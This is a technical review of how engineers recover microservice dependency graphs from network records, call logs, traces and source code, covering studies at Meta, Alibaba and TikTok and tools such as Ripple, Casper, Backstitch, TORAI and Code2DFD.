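Ripple reported no false edges in any of these tests and was the only tool whose results did not change with the network. It was slightly worse than Caretta and Coroot on the media site with direct addresses, where it missed three edges that both found. Landau and colleagues had started it from a program in the main group of services, so it never reached three smaller groups that exchanged no traffic with that group. Starting it once in each group should fix this, but the operator must first know that the groups exist.

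The identifier also stops at any intermediary that ends one connection and opens another, as many load balancers do. In the tests, this happened at a small forwarding program that Docker runs, which Ripple showed as a separate node. Landau and colleagues scored the graph as correct after treating the program as part of the link. They consider the extra node useful because an intermediary can itself cause delays. But if P, Q, R and S were behind such a load balancer, Ripple would report the same four hops as a flow log, and the same seven graphs would fit. It would recover the true edges only if the balancer rewrote addresses without opening a new connection. Ripple also cannot link services across Kafka and does not support UDP.

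Ripple added between 0.7 and 3.1 milliseconds to average response times of roughly 28 to 40 milliseconds, which many operators could accept.

### A known graph recovered in three minutes

In August 2026, Trivedi and Pranava tested a port-matching method that requires neither instrumentation nor marked packets. They wanted to plan how to move services between machines so that those that communicate a lot would run together. The method identified all 20 services in their test system within 200 accepted connections. They already knew the system's graph, and they report that the method found exactly the 32 edges it contains, out of 380 possible ones.

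Their steady traffic made the graph unusually easy to map. Eight of the ten busiest edges had 85 or 86 connections each. In a real deployment, some edges may go three minutes without a call. Trivedi and Pranava also doubt whether their way of identifying services would remain stable if hundreds of programs used the same ports.

On a busy machine with two virtual processors, recording raised the median response time of a separate application from 112 to 542 milliseconds and the 99th percentile from 0.7 to 7.9 seconds. The application was receiving 200 requests a second. Trivedi and Pranava suspect that recording competed with it for the processors, but they did not test a lighter load. They advise operators to record at quiet times, which would reduce the disruption but miss any calls that services make only when they are busy.

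Trivedi and Pranava did not compare their graph with one from traces, but they say they would run that experiment first if they continued. Netflix already has the data for it. If engineers had confirmed 800 edges in its application graph, and its network graph contained 760 of them, the network graph's recall on those edges would be 95%. This would also be a fair estimate for the whole system if the network graph were just as likely to include the edges that the metrics lack. But neither graph would include a call that no service made during the period, so comparing them would not reveal it.

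## Meta's call logs and its incomplete request traces

Services at Meta find each other by name, using software that almost all of them share, so Meta can record calls in a central log, whereas Netflix has to infer callers and callees from network addresses. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) uses such logs from March 2021 to December 2022 to graph the whole deployment. It also uses 6.5 million traces from the last day of the logs, 21 December 2022.

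On that day Meta had 18,500 services, running as more than 12 million *instances*, or copies that share a service's work. The graph has 393,622 edges, about 0.1% of the 342 million possible. This is evidence that operators of very large deployments can list which services call which. Meta had far more services than Uber but could still produce a list without asking its engineers or relying on sampled requests.

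### How the shared library identifies a call

Saokar, Demetriou and colleagues (2023), in *ServiceRouter*, describe the system that carries these calls. Most services at Meta include its library, a piece of ready-made code that developers build into their programs. If service A needs service C, the call goes as follows:

1. A's code asks the library for C by name, instead of giving a network address.
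2. The library gets the current addresses of C's instances from a copy of a central directory.
3. It picks one instance and sends the request there directly.

The library has the callee's name before it looks up any address, so an outdated address can delay the request but cannot change the name A requested. The error that gave Netflix false edges should therefore not arise.

According to Saokar and colleagues, the library carries 99% of Meta's remote procedure calls, in which one program triggers an operation in another. The other 1% go through separate proxies that run the same code, for example because the library does not support the programming language Erlang. Huye and colleagues write that their endpoint data came from the library. They do not name the source of their log of calls between services, but it is probably also the library.

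Meta can list its edges because the whole company follows a standard for how services call each other. Splitting a system into services does not provide such a standard by itself. Developers had to change the code of each service to use the library. Meta also requires every service to release new versions regularly, and 97% do so automatically, which keeps old copies of the library from lingering. Otherwise, teams decide for themselves how to build their services, and nobody coordinates the overall graph.

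### Calls and data that the logs miss

The graph covers only 21 December. Like Netflix's map, it lacks any call that did not occur during the period it covers, such as one made by a yearly job.

The 99% figure is a share of remote procedure calls, so it does not cover services that communicate in other ways. Many of Meta's front-end services also accept ordinary web requests, but Huye and colleagues left the endpoints for these requests out of their endpoint analysis because they have no standard names. As with Kafka in Krasnovsky's web shop, the logs cannot show which services exchange data through a shared database.

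The logs also do not connect the calls that belong to one request. In the five-service example, they would show that A called C and that C called E, but not whether A's request caused C to call E. Huye and colleagues do not compare the graph with an independent list of edges, so its precision and recall are unknown.

### Two figures for the number of edges

The paper's summary of its findings gives a different number of edges, "over 180,000", which is less than half of 393,622. The paper does not explain the difference, and neither does Huye's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, which repeats both figures.

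The averages in the 2023 paper fit the smaller figure. Services that receive calls have 14 callers on average, and services that make calls have 12 callees. Every edge has one caller and one callee, so the number of edges should equal 14 times the number of services that receive calls, and also 12 times the number that make them. With 393,622 edges, about 28,000 services would have to receive calls and 33,000 would have to make them, but Meta had only 18,500 services in total. With 180,000 edges, the numbers are about 13,000 and 15,000, which is possible. The larger figure may count each edge twice, once at each end. Half of it is about 197,000, which also fits the averages, but this explanation is a guess.

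Meta has released data that could settle how many edges its service dependency graph has. *Importing the Meta ATC 2023 Trace Summary Data*, a 2026 note from the developers of the microservice modeling tool motel, describes a table of 18,571 services with the number of callers and callees of each. Adding up the callee counts should give the number of edges.

The difference between the two figures affects comparisons between companies. *Complexity at Scale* reports that Meta's graph is ten times as dense as Alibaba's, where density is the share of possible edges that exist. Without rounding, the ratio is about nine with the larger figure and about four with the smaller one.

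Outsiders can only count the edges in Meta's dependency graph, because the released table does not name each service's callees. The release also has no complete traces. It contains 40 million records of a service calling others, but no identifiers to link them into longer paths. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) used Alibaba's data instead because Meta's lacked complete dependency information. An overseer outside Meta would therefore need the company's cooperation to see which services call which.

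### What counts as one service

Meta's list of nodes was also doubtful. On an average day, 60% of the service names consisted of "inference_platform", a model type and a random number. Meta's engineers told Huye and colleagues that these names came from a single platform that hosts machine-learning models for many internal users. The platform gives each user's model its own service name so that Meta's scheduler, the software that assigns programs to machines, can start and scale each model separately.

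Other platforms appear as a single service however much they contain. The ML Scheduler, for example, runs training jobs for machine-learning models and has more than 270,000 instances under one name. Some databases also appear as one service and do their own scheduling and monitoring. The main front end, www, has 11,359 endpoints, whereas the median service has one. The www code is older than Meta's microservice design and serves many purposes.

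Both ways of naming are reasonable, but they produce different graphs. Suppose a platform hosts 100 models and a news feed uses three of them. If each model has its own name, the graph has 100 nodes for the platform and three edges from the feed to the models it uses. If the platform has one name, the graph has one node for the platform and one edge from the feed, so it doesn't show which models the feed uses. Separate names are more useful for finding which services depend on a particular model, but a name that is a random number doesn't show what the model does.

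Huye and colleagues found these cases by looking for common patterns in the names and for services with unusually many instances. They report that Meta has no systematic way to identify the others. To see how much such cases matter, they recalculated their results without the inference platform and the ML Scheduler, and called all the remaining services "regular":

| Measure | All services | Regular services |
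|---|---|---|
| Number of services | 18,500 | 7,400 |
| Number of instances | over 12 million | 11.2 million |
| Median instances per service | 34 | 8 |
| Average number of callers | 14 | 19 |
| Average number of callees | 12 | 15 |
| Most callers of any one service | 14,084 | 2,968 |

Removing two platforms cut the number of services by 60% and changed which service appeared most central. In the full graph, the service with the most callers is a vault that stores credentials, and 78% of its callers belong to the two platforms. In the reduced graph, it is a counting service that helps limit the rate of requests. The figure of 7,400 is also imprecise, because it still includes databases and other platforms that may group many parts under one name.

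Meta defines a service by its business purpose, such as storing a photo feed for quick access, which leaves developers a lot of room for interpretation. Other companies do not share a standard definition. Huye describes interviews with 12 practitioners who did not agree on how to describe microservices. This makes comparisons of size less reliable. Alibaba had 64,751 services with 1.9 million instances, and *Complexity at Scale* suggests that Alibaba may split its functions more finely than Meta does, but naming habits could affect the number of services as much.

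### How quickly the list changes

Meta introduced 180,000 new service names during the 22 months, or about 270 a day, and later retired 89.7% of them. A name counts as new if it had not appeared in the logs before, and as retired if it never appeared again. A renamed service would therefore count as one retired name and one new name.

Most of this turnover came from the inference platform, as its users started and stopped models. Regular services were much more stable. Of all those that appeared during the period, 7.7% disappeared within a week and 40% lasted throughout. Of the services on the two platforms, 54% disappeared within a week and none lasted throughout.

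The 40% figure understates how long established services last because it also counts services that started partway through the 22 months. If 60 services existed at the start, 40 of them survived to the end, and another 40 arrived along the way, then 40% of all 100 services lasted throughout, but so did two-thirds of the original ones. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with Uber's, where half of the services turned over every year and a half.

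*Complexity at Scale* gives the median numbers of services added and retired each day, but it seems to have swapped the two companies' names. It lists five new services and 10.5 retirements for Meta, and 12 and four for Alibaba. However, its 14-day totals for Alibaba are 64 new services and 157 retirements, or about five and 11 a day. Meta's medians are therefore probably 12 and four, and they almost certainly exclude the inference platform's names. At 12 new services a day, a month-old list would be missing up to about 360 of Meta's 7,400 regular services.

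### How traces lose branches

Huye and colleagues followed individual requests using traces from Canopy, Meta's tracing system. They chose three *profiles*, or sets of rules about which requests to record. Together these supplied 0.5% of the traces Canopy collected that day. In the table, depth is the number of layers of calls, with the first recorded service as layer one. A service that handles several calls in one trace counts as several executions.

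| Profile | Traces | Median executions per trace | Median distinct services | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing advertisements | 3.2 million | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Loading notifications | 87,000 | 498 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Ranking items such as posts | 3.3 million | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |

Meta's teams can attach a profile to any service, so a trace may start in the middle of a request. The ranking traces always do, because the ranking service receives its calls from other services. These traces don't include what those services did earlier.

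Branches can also end too early, for three main reasons:

- **Rate limits.** Each profile has a maximum rate of recording. The advertising profile, for example, allows 65 traces a second or 160 megabytes of data a minute. A service that reaches its limit stops recording further requests.
- **Dropped records.** The tracing software may lose records after services have created them.
- **Missing instrumentation.** Some services have no tracing code.

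Late records cause a similar problem. Canopy treats a trace as finished when no record has arrived for a set time. It puts records that arrive afterwards into a separate group that later analysis ignores.

When a branch ends early, the caller's record may still show that it sent a message. Canopy then adds an *inferred* service to the end of the branch, sometimes without a name. If C in the five-service example has no instrumentation, the trace can show that A called something, and perhaps that it was C, but the calls from C to D and E are missing.

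In the ranking profile, 80% of the paths that reached depth 3 ended there in an inferred service. Huye and colleagues could not identify any of these services as databases, where paths often end naturally. They say most ranking traces are unaffected because the average depth is only 2.3, but that average may be too low because losing a branch also makes a trace look shallower. A request that passed through five services in turn but lost its records after the second would count as a shallow trace. The average depth may also be too low in the other two profiles, where branches ended early mainly beyond it.

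Meta builds its dependency graph from the logs, so the branches lost from traces do not necessarily leave gaps in the graph. If C calls E through the shared library, the log can include the edge even when every trace lacks it. But Meta cannot follow a particular request through the calls missing from its trace.

### Why a caller's name predicts callees better than the number of calls

If services behaved regularly, engineers could fill some of these gaps by prediction. Huye and colleagues tested how much they could predict from a caller's name, meaning the service together with the endpoint that received the request. Depending on the profile, 54% to 72% of names were easy cases because their callers made no further calls or only one. The remaining callers made varying numbers of calls, which were hard to predict from their names.

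The name was a better guide to which services a caller would use. An endpoint's code largely determines which services it needs, while the data in a request can determine how often it calls them. Loading 500 notifications may require the same storage service as loading ten, but it needs more calls, especially because Meta spreads its data across many machines. The median notifications trace could therefore have 498 executions but only 13 distinct services. Among callers whose number of calls varied, database access made up at least 61% of the calls in the notifications profile and 72% in the ranking profile, but only 36% in the advertising profile.

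Huye and colleagues then ignored repeated calls and compared the sets of services and endpoints that each caller used. On average, a caller used 28 different sets in the advertising and notifications profiles and 12 in the ranking profile. In the advertising profile, 80% of callers used one set more than half the time, as did 72% in the notifications profile and 82% in the ranking profile.

These shares include callers that make only one call, which are easy to predict. If all of those callers had a dominant set, then 74% of the remaining callers in advertising and 58% in notifications also had one. Dominant sets are still useful for estimating typical behaviour, but one may account for only slightly more than half of a caller's requests.

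Prediction is much less useful for finding rare edges. The less common sets consisted mainly of callees that appeared only once, and were not just the usual set with a few additions. An engineer who filled each gap with the caller's usual callees would therefore restore the routine calls but miss the unusual ones. The tests excluded inferred services and any name that appeared fewer than 30 times in a profile, so they provide no evidence about rare callers.

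### Newer measurements

Meta does not appear to have published a newer count of its services and edges. Huye's February 2026 dissertation still uses the 2021–2022 graph, but it also measures lost trace records. Between 5% and 40% of the traces from Alibaba, Uber and Meta had *holes*, meaning one or more consecutive missing records. Holes may occur during overloads and failures, when services drop tracing work to protect their main function, so traces can be least complete when engineers most need them. Alibaba's traces also contain records that contradict one another.

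Huye proposes a partial remedy called *bridges*. Normally, if the tracing software loses C's record, the records from D and E refer to a missing caller, and the trace breaks into pieces. With bridges, services also pass along a compact note about the request's earlier path, so the software can reconnect D and E to A. A prototype reconnected broken traces in a small test application and added little delay. Bridges rely on each service to pass the note on, so they would not reveal what happens beyond a service without instrumentation.

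Meta is also mapping how data moves, which its call logs do not show. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes a graph of data flows across the company's AI, data-warehouse and web systems. The graph has billions of edges, but each represents a flow of data, so their number is not comparable with the number of calls between services. Such a graph could help an investigator trace where a customer's details went, including through a shared database that the call graph shows only as a common callee.

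## Broken and contradictory call records at Alibaba and TikTok

Unlike Meta, the Chinese online retail and cloud company Alibaba has published two large sets of traces that outsiders can use to follow a request from service to service. *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) found that many of these traces contain contradictory information. At TikTok, Dang and colleagues studied a related fault, in which services process a request but lose its identifier.

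### What Alibaba published

The first dataset covers 12 hours in 2021 and contains 20 million traces. According to Alibaba, it describes nearly 20,000 microservices on more than 10,000 machines. The second covers 13 days in 2022 and contains an estimated 13 billion traces.

Luo, Xu and Lu (2021), in *Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance*, analysed Alibaba's traces first. They use "call graph" to mean the calls that serve one request, not the company-wide dependency graph. They found that these graphs are roughly tree-shaped and heavy-tailed in size, with a few far larger than the rest, and that many services were hot spots. They also built a mathematical model that generates artificial call graphs with the same properties.

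Each row of the data describes a call. It gives the request's identifier, the caller, the callee, the response time and a dotted number for the call's place in the request. A service numbers each call it makes by adding a dot and a new number to the one it received. In the five-service example, the user's request to A would be 0, and the other calls would follow from it:

| Call | Number |
|---|---|
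| A→B | 0.1 |
| A→C | 0.2 |
| C→D | 0.2.1 |
| C→E | 0.2.2 |

An ordinary two-way call should leave two rows, one from the caller and one from the called service, with the same number and the same two names. A program can then rebuild the request by placing each call under the call whose number its own number extends.

### Traces that contradict themselves

Huye and colleagues checked all of the 2021 data and 12 hours of the 2022 data against these rules. For each problem, the table gives the share of traces in which it occurs at least once.

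| Problem | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A call has only one of its two rows | 99.48% | 85.77% |
| A row lacks the name of the caller or callee | 94.2% | 67.05% |
| A call in the middle of the request has no rows at all | 35.23% | 11.42% |
| A number has more rows than one call should leave | 30.16% | 6.86% |
| A row's caller is not the callee of the call above it | 33% | 7.94% |
| Rows with the same number have different callees | 26.84% | 2.56% |

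Some of these rates are uncertain because the paper's text gives different values. For example, it gives 42.18% instead of 30.16% for extra rows in 2021.

The two most common problems do little harm. If one of a call's two rows is missing, the other still contains both names, and if a name is missing from one row, the other often has it. The other four problems can change the shape of the request. Huye and colleagues attribute them to the tracing system losing data or a service giving several calls the same number.

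To see what a repeated number does, suppose that C labels both of its calls 0.2.1, and that E goes on to call a sixth service, F:

| Number | Caller | Callee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | C |
| 0.2.1 | C | D |
| 0.2.1 | C | E |
| 0.2.1.1 | E | F |

A call can have only one callee, so a program that assumes the numbers are correct keeps the first row for 0.2.1 and drops the second, which removes E. It then places F beneath D, because 0.2.1.1 extends 0.2.1. The rebuilt request lacks C→E and E→F and has a false edge, D→F. The program gives no warning because the remaining numbers form a consistent hierarchy.

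### How Casper repairs a trace

Huye and colleagues wrote a program called Casper that compares the numbers with the names. It would repair the example as follows:

1. The rows for 0.2.1 have two different callees, so Casper treats them as two calls and labels them 0.2.1-D-1 and 0.2.1-E-1.
2. The row for F gives E as the caller. C called E only once, so Casper places F beneath that call.

If C had called E twice under the same number, Casper could not determine which of the two calls led to F, so it would delete the call to F and everything beneath it.

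Casper also has to estimate how many calls share a number. In the 2022 data, a two-way call leaves at most two rows, so five rows from C to E under one number mean at least three calls. The true count may be higher because rows can be missing.

Lost calls are easier to restore. If both rows for A→C are missing but C→D is recorded as 0.2.1, there must have been a call numbered 0.2. Casper adds it, taking the caller's name from the call above and the callee's from the call below. If two consecutive calls are missing, it can restore both but cannot name the service between them. Casper added at least one call to 30.47% of the 2021 traces it processed and to 8.77% of those from 2022.

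Huye and colleagues ran Casper on random samples of 2.2 million traces from 2021 and 5.1 million from 2022. Before repair, 58.32% of the 2021 traces and 86.42% of the 2022 traces had a complete structure. Casper raised these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%.

A trace is "complete" here if Casper did not have to leave out any recorded call, even if the trace lacks some calls that occurred. For example, if the tracing system loses C→E, the last call on its branch, no surviving number extends 0.2.2 and the trace looks intact. The 98.6% figure therefore does not measure recall.

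These errors damage traces more than they damage a list of edges. Casper deletes a call from E to F when E might have received the request in either of two calls, but the deleted row is still evidence that E calls F. Someone who only wants the service dependency graph can collect the caller and callee names directly from the rows, as long as the names are correct. That is less certain for rows whose caller does not match the call above.

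### What the errors do to studies of the data

By May 2024, 137 papers had cited Luo and colleagues' study, according to Huye, Liu and Sambasivan's conference slides. The effect on a study depends on how its authors handled the errors. Huye and colleagues rebuilt the 2021 sample in four ways and obtained these averages:

| Treatment of errors | Services per trace, counting repeats | Depth | Most calls by one service |
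|---|---|---|---|
| Discard any trace whose shape is in doubt | 12.22 | 4.84 | 5.30 |
| Cut each branch at its first error | 15.50 | 4.56 | 5.91 |
| Ignore the errors | 29.11 | 5.26 | 8.97 |
| Repair with Casper | 33.08 | 6.40 | 10.73 |

Discarding doubtful traces gives an average trace size little more than a third of Casper's, because larger requests have more calls that can go wrong and so are discarded more often. If each call had an independent 1% chance of an error, 95% of requests with five calls would be kept, but only 37% of those with 100 calls. Ignoring the errors gives an average only 12% below Casper's but produces some false edges, such as D→F.

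Huye and colleagues warn that Luo and colleagues' results may be unreliable, because Luo and colleagues' paper does not mention the errors or any correction for them. The finding that call graphs are heavy-tailed would probably still hold, because the median 2021 trace is the same size with Casper as when the errors are ignored, and Casper makes only the larger traces larger. The model for artificial call graphs is more doubtful because it imitates the detailed shape of the data, so any distortion would carry over into experiments that rely on it.

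The short recording period is a separate weakness. *Complexity at Scale* argues that 12 hours is too short to be confident that the findings are complete, and a job that runs only in the other half of the day would be missing. It says Luo and colleagues' study covered 12 hours, but Huye and colleagues say the study used seven days of data, part of which Alibaba released.

Huye and colleagues recommend the 2022 data, which have fewer errors, but they cannot tell whether the two datasets cover the same applications. Traces that need no repair have an average size of 12.22 in the 2021 data and 4.98 in the 2022 data. They therefore suggest that researchers test their work on both. Their research group, the DOCC Lab at Tufts University, has released Casper's code and copies of both datasets that keep each trace's rows in one file.

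Casper works because Alibaba's records contain redundant information. It can use the service names to correct the call numbers, and use the numbers to fill gaps between the names. Traces in the OpenTelemetry format lack this redundancy. When the tracing software loses a parent span, the child's pointer doesn't show how many further calls are missing above the parent. Alibaba's extra information requires longer identifiers, which increase the size of every message between services.

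### How a queue loses a request

At Alibaba, some calls had the wrong number but still belonged to an identifiable request. At TikTok, many calls lose their request altogether, often inside a single service. Dang and colleagues give the example of a service that puts off part of its work:

1. A request arrives with the trace identifier T1. The service's handler, the code that receives requests, puts a task in a queue.
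2. The task contains the data needed for the work but not T1.
3. A worker, another part of the same program, takes the task from the queue and calls a second service.
4. The tracing software finds no identifier, so it starts a new trace, T2.

The work still gets done, but the call under T2 now appears at the root of a trace, as if it were a new request. Dang and colleagues describe such calls as "root-like".

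TikTok's call metrics still record which service made the call and which received it, so a list of edges built from those metrics can include this edge. But the reason for the call is missing. An engineer who follows T1 will never reach the second service, and a planner who wants to know which user actions create that service's workload will leave out the action that led to this call.

The lost information, which engineers call the request's context, can also include a deadline, a priority, the user's identity or a label marking the request as a test. Other services act on this information while the request is running. Analysts can sometimes infer a missing link afterwards, using methods such as Casper, but this doesn't get the deadline to the services that needed it during the request.

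Standard tracing software passes the context along only in the situations its developers anticipated, so it misses many custom queues and libraries. Copying the context everywhere would cause new errors. For example, a delayed retry should stay linked to its request but must not inherit a deadline that has already passed, and a batch that combines work from several requests has no single parent.

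### Which suspicious calls are broken

In a snapshot from 28 July 2025, Dang and colleagues classified 673 of 1,133 services, or 59.4%, as having at least one break. They found candidates by searching the call metrics for root-like calls. Where the network software allowed it, they also sent a marked request into a service and checked whether the mark appeared in the service's outgoing calls.

Most root-like calls turned out not to be broken. Dang and colleagues examined 1,088 of them from 73 services:

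| What the call was | Share |
|---|---|
| Work that no user request caused, or that developers had detached on purpose | 53.3% |
| A mismatch in configuration or in how long the work should last | 20.2% |
| Part of a request that had lost its context | 15.6% |
| A call by a helper program without its own service identity | 10.8% |

The figure of 673 services may be too high, since the share of real breaks is low and the paper does not report how many of those cases its authors confirmed. But the two results are compatible, because the 73 services had about 15 root-like calls each, and if each call had an independent 15.6% chance of being a real break, 92% of such services would have at least one. The true share of services with a break could be lower, since one faulty library can affect many calls in the same service and breaks therefore probably cluster.

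Reconnecting every suspicious call would create mostly false links, so engineers have to investigate each one, and the cause may be far from the symptom. In 123 cases linked to shared libraries, 80.5% of the broken calls were at least eight layers deep in the service graph. The 20 cases that engineers repaired by hand took a median of 90 minutes each, before review and release.

### Repair by replay

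Backstitch, the system that Dang and colleagues built, relies on the fact that the work still happens. It can therefore run the work again and watch for the suspicious call. An AI coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, reads and changes the code, while the surrounding software controls what the agent may do at each stage. For the queue example, the loop goes as follows:

1. **Replay.** Backstitch runs an unmodified copy of the service in a test environment, first idle and then with requests. If the worker's call appears only when requests arrive, it belongs to them. If it also appears when the service is idle, it probably comes from a timer or other background work.
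2. **Localise.** The agent starts at the call and reads backwards through the code, including any libraries. It looks for the last point where T1 is present and the first where it is missing, which in this case are the two sides of the queue.
3. **Fix.** The agent chooses a repair from a collection that engineers have approved. Here it attaches T1 to the task but not the handler's deadline, restores T1 while the worker runs the task, and clears it before the next one. If no approved repair fits, it leaves the code alone.
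4. **Replay again.** Backstitch sends the same requests to the changed service. The worker must still make the call, now under T1, and unrelated work must not have acquired T1.

The code's owners then review the change and decide whether to release it. This safeguard would matter just as much if such agents maintained the records people use to oversee AI.

Much of Backstitch's ability comes from its collection of repairs. Dang and colleagues tested the system on 78 broken calls in 14 services that engineers had already fixed. Codex with GPT-5.4 edited the right place for six of the calls on its own and for all 78 inside Backstitch. Without the collection, Backstitch still found all 78 places, but at least 39 of its repairs were clearly wrong. The test supplied the broken call each time, so it does not measure how well Backstitch finds breaks.

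### What improved

From 28 April to 18 August 2026, Dang and colleagues tracked the services behind 27 important functions, such as logging in and loading the main video feed. They counted each combination of caller, callee and requested operation once. By the end there were 26,136 combinations across 2,587 services. Excluding known exceptions such as timers, the share of combinations with a break fell from 20.12% to 8.55% over 112 days of data. Weighted by traffic, it fell from 6.90% to 1.87%.

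The fall does not seem to result from the company labelling more calls as exceptions, since the rate with exceptions included fell by a similar amount, from 32.52% to 19.82%. It is less clear how much of the fall Backstitch caused, because engineers also made repairs by hand during those months, and the services and their traffic changed. Dang and colleagues present the trend as background, not as an estimate of Backstitch's effect.

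The evidence about timing is stronger. Dang and colleagues followed 240 calls in 16 services before and after the first release following each repair. The break rate was 90.46% in the two weeks before the release and 4.69% from the eighth to the 31st day after it. Most of the drop came on the day of release, when the rate fell from 79.92% to 16.46%. The calls kept appearing in the data, so the rate did not fall merely because the services had stopped making those calls.

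The 240 calls came from a list of repairs that the company had already recorded as successful, so this result is not a success rate. Backstitch's batch mode, which works through many cases without an engineer supervising, is a better guide. In that mode, 192 of the 280 released repairs with a recorded outcome worked (68.6%). In the supervised mode, 424 of 442 repairs with a recorded outcome worked, but another 1,225 cases had no recorded outcome.

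Successful repairs seem to last. After 30 days, Dang and colleagues could still observe 82 repaired calls that belonged to user requests, and none had broken again.

### What remains broken

On 18 August, 2,235 combinations still had a break that was not a known exception. The break rate fell from 13.59% to 5.93% for services written in Go, but only from 63.48% to 58.33% for those written in Java.

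Backstitch's operators excluded 1,276 cases from the batch campaign. The largest group, 482, came from helper programs. In 222 others, the agent found no path in the source code that led to the call. Another 210 needed an unreleased library fix, and 114 needed an upgrade that would have broken existing code.

Repairing one break can also reveal others, because when a service loses the context, there is no way to see whether the services it calls would pass it on. In the part of the system serving the main feed, the first search found 586 services with a break and the second found 637 more. Four later searches found 414, 157, 51 and 37. The decline suggests that the backlog is finite, though new code keeps adding to it.

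Changes to monitoring can themselves cause problems. In June 2026, the owner of one service withdrew an update after the service's reported response time rose by about 300%. The figure rose because a tracing library included in the update was counting the service's own periodic jobs as user requests, not because the service had become slower.

All seven authors work for TikTok or Douyin Vision, so these figures are a company's account of its own tool. They still include some unflattering results, such as the 88 batch repairs that failed.

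### Diagnosing faults when services are missing

Missing records matter most during a failure. If E becomes slow in the five-service example, C has to wait for E, and A has to wait for C. With a complete graph, an engineer can follow the delay from A through C to E. If C→E is missing, the path ends at C, and the engineer may spend the outage examining C even though it is healthy.

Many automatic diagnosis tools build a graph from traces and search it for the cause of a failure, so they cannot identify a service that is missing from the graph. *TORAI* shows that such gaps exist even in the small demonstration systems that researchers use for testing. Traces are missing for four of the 11 services in Online Boutique, 37 of the 64 in Train Ticket and all 11 in Sock Shop.

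The method that the paper proposes does without the graph:

1. It collects measurements such as processor use and response times, counts of log messages, and any traces that exist.
2. It scores how abnormal each measurement became during the failure, as the largest distance from the normal average in standard deviations. If a service normally uses 20% of its processor, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a jump to 60% scores 20.
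3. It combines the scores for each service and groups services with similar results. A service without traces simply gets a zero for that source.
4. Within each group, it uses statistical tests to estimate which abnormal measurements caused the others.
5. It ranks the services, starting with the most abnormal group, and then picks out the measurements or log messages in each service that changed most.

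The paper tests this on 270 failures caused deliberately, for example by overloading a service's processor or dropping its network traffic. The table shows how often the faulty service ranked first or in the top three, for the whole method and for the abnormality scores alone.

| System | TORAI: first / top three | Scores alone: first / top three |
|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 83% / 95% | 82% / 94% |
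| Sock Shop | 84% / 96% | 80% / 95% |
| Train Ticket | 77% / 92% | 71% / 87% |

The results for Sock Shop are the most relevant, because two of the competing tools could not run there without traces. But most of TORAI's accuracy comes from the simple scores, and the causal analysis adds only a few percentage points. BARO, an earlier method that also needs no call graph, matched TORAI's 96% top-three accuracy on Sock Shop, although it ranked the faulty service first in only 7% of cases. Comparisons with BARO on the other two systems, Online Boutique and Train Ticket, are hard to trust because the paper prints the same figures for both when BARO uses measurements. The figures match for all six types of fault, which looks like a copying error.

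The paper also reports results for ten real failures at a large internet provider. TORAI ranked the cause in the top three in all ten cases and first in six, while BARO ranked it in the top three in nine and first in seven. Ten failures are too few to show which method is better.

In another test, the paper removes traces from a growing share of the traced services. On Train Ticket, TORAI's average accuracy over lists of one to five suspects fell from 89% with all the available traces to 71.6% when 70% of the traced services had lost theirs. With no traces at all, it was 83%. The paper suggests that partial traces add noise. If so, the result supports Netflix's view that incomplete dependency information can be worse than none, at least for this method. But the test removed all traces from the chosen services, so it does not show what would happen if services kept their traces but lost some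 of the links between them, as at TikTok.

TORAI depends on the faulty service behaving abnormally. If E returns wrong prices at normal speed and without errors, and only its callers fail, TORAI will rank the callers first. An engineer then has to work back from the callers to E, which again requires knowing that they call E.

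## Nine source-code analysis tools tested on 17 small applications

Unlike traces and network records, static analysis can find calls that have never run, such as B's fallback call to E in the five-service example. In June 2025, Schneider and colleagues published a comparison of nine tools that recover a system's structure this way. The best, Code2DFD, found 83% of the edges, and 8% of the edges it reported were false. The test applications were far smaller than the deployments at Netflix or Meta.

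### Thirteen tools, four of them left out

Schneider and colleagues repeated an earlier survey's search of four academic databases and also searched Google, X, Reddit and Medium. The 315 web results led to only one suitable tool, a commercial product called ContextMap. The other 12 are open source, and most began as research prototypes. Four tools dropped out before the comparison:

- Prophet2 did not compile, and its main developers had left academia.
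- microTOM reads files in the same way as microMiner, another tool on the list.
- authz-flow-analysis looks for operations that create, read, change or delete data, which no other tool does.
- protoc-gen-scip handles only remote procedure calls, and the test applications use ordinary web requests instead.

The last omission limits how far the study's results apply to large companies. Meta's services rely on remote procedure calls, but few open-source applications do, so the comparison includes no tool designed for code like Meta's.

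The 17 test applications are open-source Java programs, mostly built with Spring, a framework for web services. Each has 5 to 17 components and 6 to 42 connections, and together they have 182 components and 385 connections. The components include services, databases, and outside systems such as mail servers.

In *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java*, Schneider and Scandariato (2023) describe how they made the answer key. One researcher read each application's code and documentation and drew a diagram. Three others then independently checked a random sample of about a tenth of the 1,989 items in the diagrams.

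The diagrams show data flow, so they differ slightly from a service dependency graph. An arrow runs from the component that provides data to the one that uses it. If a service fetches its settings from a configuration server, the arrow starts at the server, even though the service makes the call. A tool that finds a connection but reverses it is therefore counted as having one missing edge and one false edge.

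### How the tools find services and edges

The simplest technique is to read the Docker Compose or Kubernetes deployment files. Attack Graph Generator and microMiner rely entirely on these files, which are quick to read and rarely ambiguous. However, 65 components of the test applications do not appear in them. The files can also omit calls between services. A Docker Compose file can list a service's dependencies, but developers do not have to include every service it calls.

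Other tools search the code for *annotations*, which are labels that switch on ready-made functions in a Java program. Schneider and Scandariato, who built Code2DFD, illustrate this with PiggyMetrics, one of the test applications:

1. Code2DFD reads the build and deployment files and lists the services, including notification-service and account-service.
2. It searches the code of notification-service for annotations it knows and finds `@FeignClient(name = "account-service")`, which sets up a connection to another service.
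3. It takes the name from the annotation, matches it to the list and adds an edge.

Developers also invent their own names, which no tool can know in advance. Code2DFD handles these by searching in rounds. If a developer creates a password encoder from a known library and names it `encoder`, the first search finds the library's name, and the next looks for `encoder` and finds the line where the service encodes a password.

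Prophet relies partly on heuristics, such as treating every top-level folder as a component and looking for function names that developers commonly choose. It found only 27 of the 182 components. It also reported 21 false ones because many folders contain something other than a service.

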